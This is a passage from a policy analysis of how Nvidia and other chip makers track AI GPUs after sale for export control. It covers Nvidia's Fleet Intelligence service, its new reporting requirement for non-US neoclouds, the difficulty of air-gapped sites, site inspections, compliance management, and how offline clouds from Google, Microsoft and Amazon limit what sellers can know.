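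Customers can turn the agent off, but the service still shows when an enrolled machine last reported. The release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* documentation describe a "last seen" time for each machine and a chart of the share online over the past ten days. An operator can have the service automatically remove machines that have been offline for a chosen period, but it records the removals and still includes those machines in inventory reports. These features would help an auditor ask about, say, 500 servers that stopped reporting in March, but not about servers that never enrolled.

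According to the same release notes, Nvidia fixed a fault that displayed duplicate serial numbers for its GB200 chips. An auditor would also expect to see duplicates if someone had copied a real chip's identity, so auditors should ask about them before accusing anyone.

### From an option to a requirement

When Nvidia presented the service in December 2025, installation was optional. Nvidia was then known for opposing tighter controls, but its engineers may have been less skeptical of tracking than its public position suggested. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who supports the Chip Security Act, has said that Nvidia privately called chip tracking feasible. His account is hard for outsiders to check, but it is consistent with the fact that Nvidia built software that estimates location.

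Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that Nvidia then required cloud providers in the region to join its monitoring service to qualify as official partners. This would put pressure on companies that want the status, but a company that buys through a small reseller may not need it.

The November requirement goes further because it applies to non-US neoclouds in general. Stanciuc notes that Bloomberg described it as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition. The timing suggests a political motive, since Jensen Huang was about to answer questions in Congress about chips reaching China. Nvidia also said it would apply BIS's new remote access rule worldwide, and it supported legislation to give that rule a firmer legal basis.

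Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs at the time. That is a small share of the chips in use. Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million:

660,000 ÷ 0.03 = 22,000,000

If each monitored GPU were as powerful as an H100, the service would cover about 0.5% of that total. If each were as powerful as a newer Blackwell chip, roughly two and a half times an H100, the share would be about 1%. The true share is probably lower because companies have installed many more chips since 2025.

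Worldwide coverage is a harsh standard, however, because many of the world's AI chips belong to large American companies that are unlikely to smuggle them. The share of chips at non-US neoclouds that the service covers would be a more useful figure, but Nvidia did not give it. Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 GPUs, more than the 100,000 that the service monitors.

The requirement may also fail to cover buyers that do not call themselves neoclouds. A front company could claim to be the servers' end user, as the buyer in the alleged Super Micro scheme did, and argue that the requirement does not apply to it. Nvidia would need to decide which companies the requirement covers and get its server builders and distributors to include it in their own contracts.

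### What happens to an offline customer?

Nvidia's announcement of the requirement includes no start date, exemption for air-gapped sites, alternative to online reporting or penalty for failing to report. Read literally, the requirement would force every non-US neocloud to connect its chips. Nvidia may not have meant that, since it also writes instructions for air-gapped installations.

The requirement would make little difference to most neoclouds because they already need a connection to serve customers. The difficult case is a neocloud that also runs an isolated cluster for one client. A hypothetical Malaysian company with 20,000 connected chips and another 2,000 in a sealed hall for the defense ministry could comply for the connected chips, but would have to ask Nvidia what to do about the others. If the ministry bought and ran its own cluster, the requirement would not apply because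 the ministry would not be a neocloud.

Operators can edit the files that the agent produces in offline mode, so these may not be an adequate substitute for the signed reports from Nvidia's online service. Nvidia wrote the instructions for offline mode before it announced the requirement, and did not specify in them whether such files would satisfy an auditor.

A stronger substitute would have the GPU sign its measurements offline. Intel has built part of what this would need. Its Trust Authority service can check Nvidia GPUs with a verifier on the customer's own premises, but the verifier still needs Nvidia's reference values and its confirmation that the GPU's certificate is valid. Staff at an air-gapped site could carry in copies of both, but the copies would go out of date, so the site might accept a certificate that Nvidia had canceled the week before. The check also wouldn't show where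 the GPU is, so Nvidia would still have to send someone to confirm its location.

The lack of a stated penalty matters most for dishonest customers. Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to a neocloud that stopped reporting, or end its partner status. Either threat would be serious for a company that buys new chips every year, but would mean little to a front company that planned to disappear after one large order.

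### Site visits and new managers

Nvidia also says it will continue its "post-shipment verifications", which are visits to customers' sites to check that products remain where the rules permit. These visits suit offline sites because they don't require a network connection. In the announcement, Nvidia does not say how many visits it makes, how it chooses the sites or whether its staff switch the servers on.

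Nvidia asked the right questions when it audited Megaspeed, but if its staff only read labels, replicas could have fooled them, as replicas allegedly fooled Super Micro's auditors.

A seller that inspects its own customers also has a conflict of interest, because it may lose a buyer if it finds diverted chips. Nvidia has made management changes that could reduce this problem. In November, its board created a committee to oversee export compliance and national security. The company is also hiring a chief compliance officer, who will report to both Huang and the board. Its chief security officer will report directly to Huang. A new vice president will lead a team of people with government experience. Martin reports that the team will test the national security risk of products, services and customers.

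Reporting to the board is useful because a compliance officer who reported only to the chief executive might struggle to challenge a sale the chief executive wanted. But the position was vacant when Nvidia announced it, and Nvidia did not say whether the officer could block a shipment.

More monitoring also changes Nvidia's legal position, because a seller's liability depends largely on what it knew. If 2,000 chips at one customer stopped reporting and Nvidia kept supplying that customer, prosecutors could argue that it had ignored a warning. This gives Nvidia a good reason to investigate gaps in its data, but it also gives any chip maker a reason to be cautious about collecting the data.

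### Resellers expect delays

Some of Nvidia's business partners worry about the extra work. Martin interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that set up a regional hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin supported measures that keep chips away from smugglers but called the new US rules "another hurdle", and said it was too early to know how much they would slow business. Customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced more compliance requirements. Rudometkin also worried about "vilifying an entire region."

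These complaints are mainly about BIS's new license requirements, not Fleet Intelligence. Rudometkin said the company would gladly adopt the software if promising to use it helped customers get approved. That is one reseller's view, but it suggests a practical deal in which BIS approves connected customers faster if they agree to monitoring. A lawful air-gapped buyer could not accept that deal, so BIS would have to offer it something similar, such as faster approval if it agrees to an inspection.

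### AMD and other chip designers

Much less is publicly known about location checks by other designers. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, publishes software that reads the temperature, power and activity of its data-center GPUs. The software sends those readings to the operator's own monitoring system, not to AMD. Nvidia's requirement does not bind AMD's customers. The Chip Security Act would cover both companies' data-center chips, which is one advantage of a law over a single supplier's terms.

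Google and Amazon also design AI chips, but they have mostly installed them in data centers they run and rented out the computing power. They know where these chips are without sending a ping and can inspect them in person. It is harder for them to find out who their customers are. If a designer sells its chips to other companies, it has the same problem as Nvidia, which is knowing where the chips are after the sale.

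### Clouds built to stay offline

Google and Microsoft have business reasons to make disconnection easier. Google sells a version of its cloud, Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, that never has to connect to Google or the internet. It runs on hardware at the customer's site, and since August 2025 it has been able to run Google's Gemini models on Nvidia GPUs. Customers can operate the system themselves or have Google or another contractor run it.

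Microsoft's closest equivalent is a disconnected version of Azure Local, which puts the controls for its cloud software on the customer's own servers. According to its documentation, Microsoft gives access only to customers who show a valid business need to operate offline, such as a regulation or a site with no reliable connection. This is a useful precedent for chip controls because the customer has to explain the isolation before it begins. However, Microsoft screens customers only for its own software, so a chip buyer can avoid the screening by using other software.

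Both companies' updates reach the site by manual transfer, as Nvidia's do, and staff check each package's digital signature to make sure nobody has altered it. The seller knows that someone downloaded the package, but not whether anyone installed it or on how many servers.

Microsoft also sells AI programs, for tasks such as translation and speech recognition, that customers can run offline. The customer first connects to download a license file with an expiry date, and can then run the program without a connection until that date. The program records its use on the customer's machine. This arrangement resembles offline licensing for chips, and its commercial use suggests that ordinary customers will accept permissions that expire. But an expired license stops only Microsoft's program, not the GPU, so the GPU's owner can load a free model instead.

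When something breaks, staff at the site collect error logs, check them for secrets and send them out from another machine. If the site cannot release its logs, an engineer with a security clearance has to visit. Requests for replacement parts can reveal more than logs. If a customer in Thailand asks for a new GPU and returns one whose serial number belongs to a server sold in Singapore, the seller has a good reason to investigate. Some secure sites destroy failed parts instead of returning them, so this clue may be missing.

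How much a seller knows after delivery depends mostly on who runs the machines.

| Arrangement | What the seller can know about the hardware | What the seller can know about use |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's staff run an isolated cloud | Location and condition of every chip | Amount of use, and often which agency or team is the customer |
| Customer runs an isolated system | Delivery address, and details in any repair requests | Whatever the customer reports |
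| Customer runs licensed software on its own servers | Little or nothing | License renewals, and usage records if the customer shares them |

An American company that runs the machines itself can therefore give much better assurance than a vendor that ships them and relies on the customer to get in touch. Amazon has run an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies since 2014, so the arrangement is practical even for highly classified work. An operator's staff can count the chips and report a missing one without connecting the site to an outside network. But a foreign government may not accept American staff inside its most secret facilities, and if it runs the cluster alone, the seller may learn nothing about the chips after delivery.
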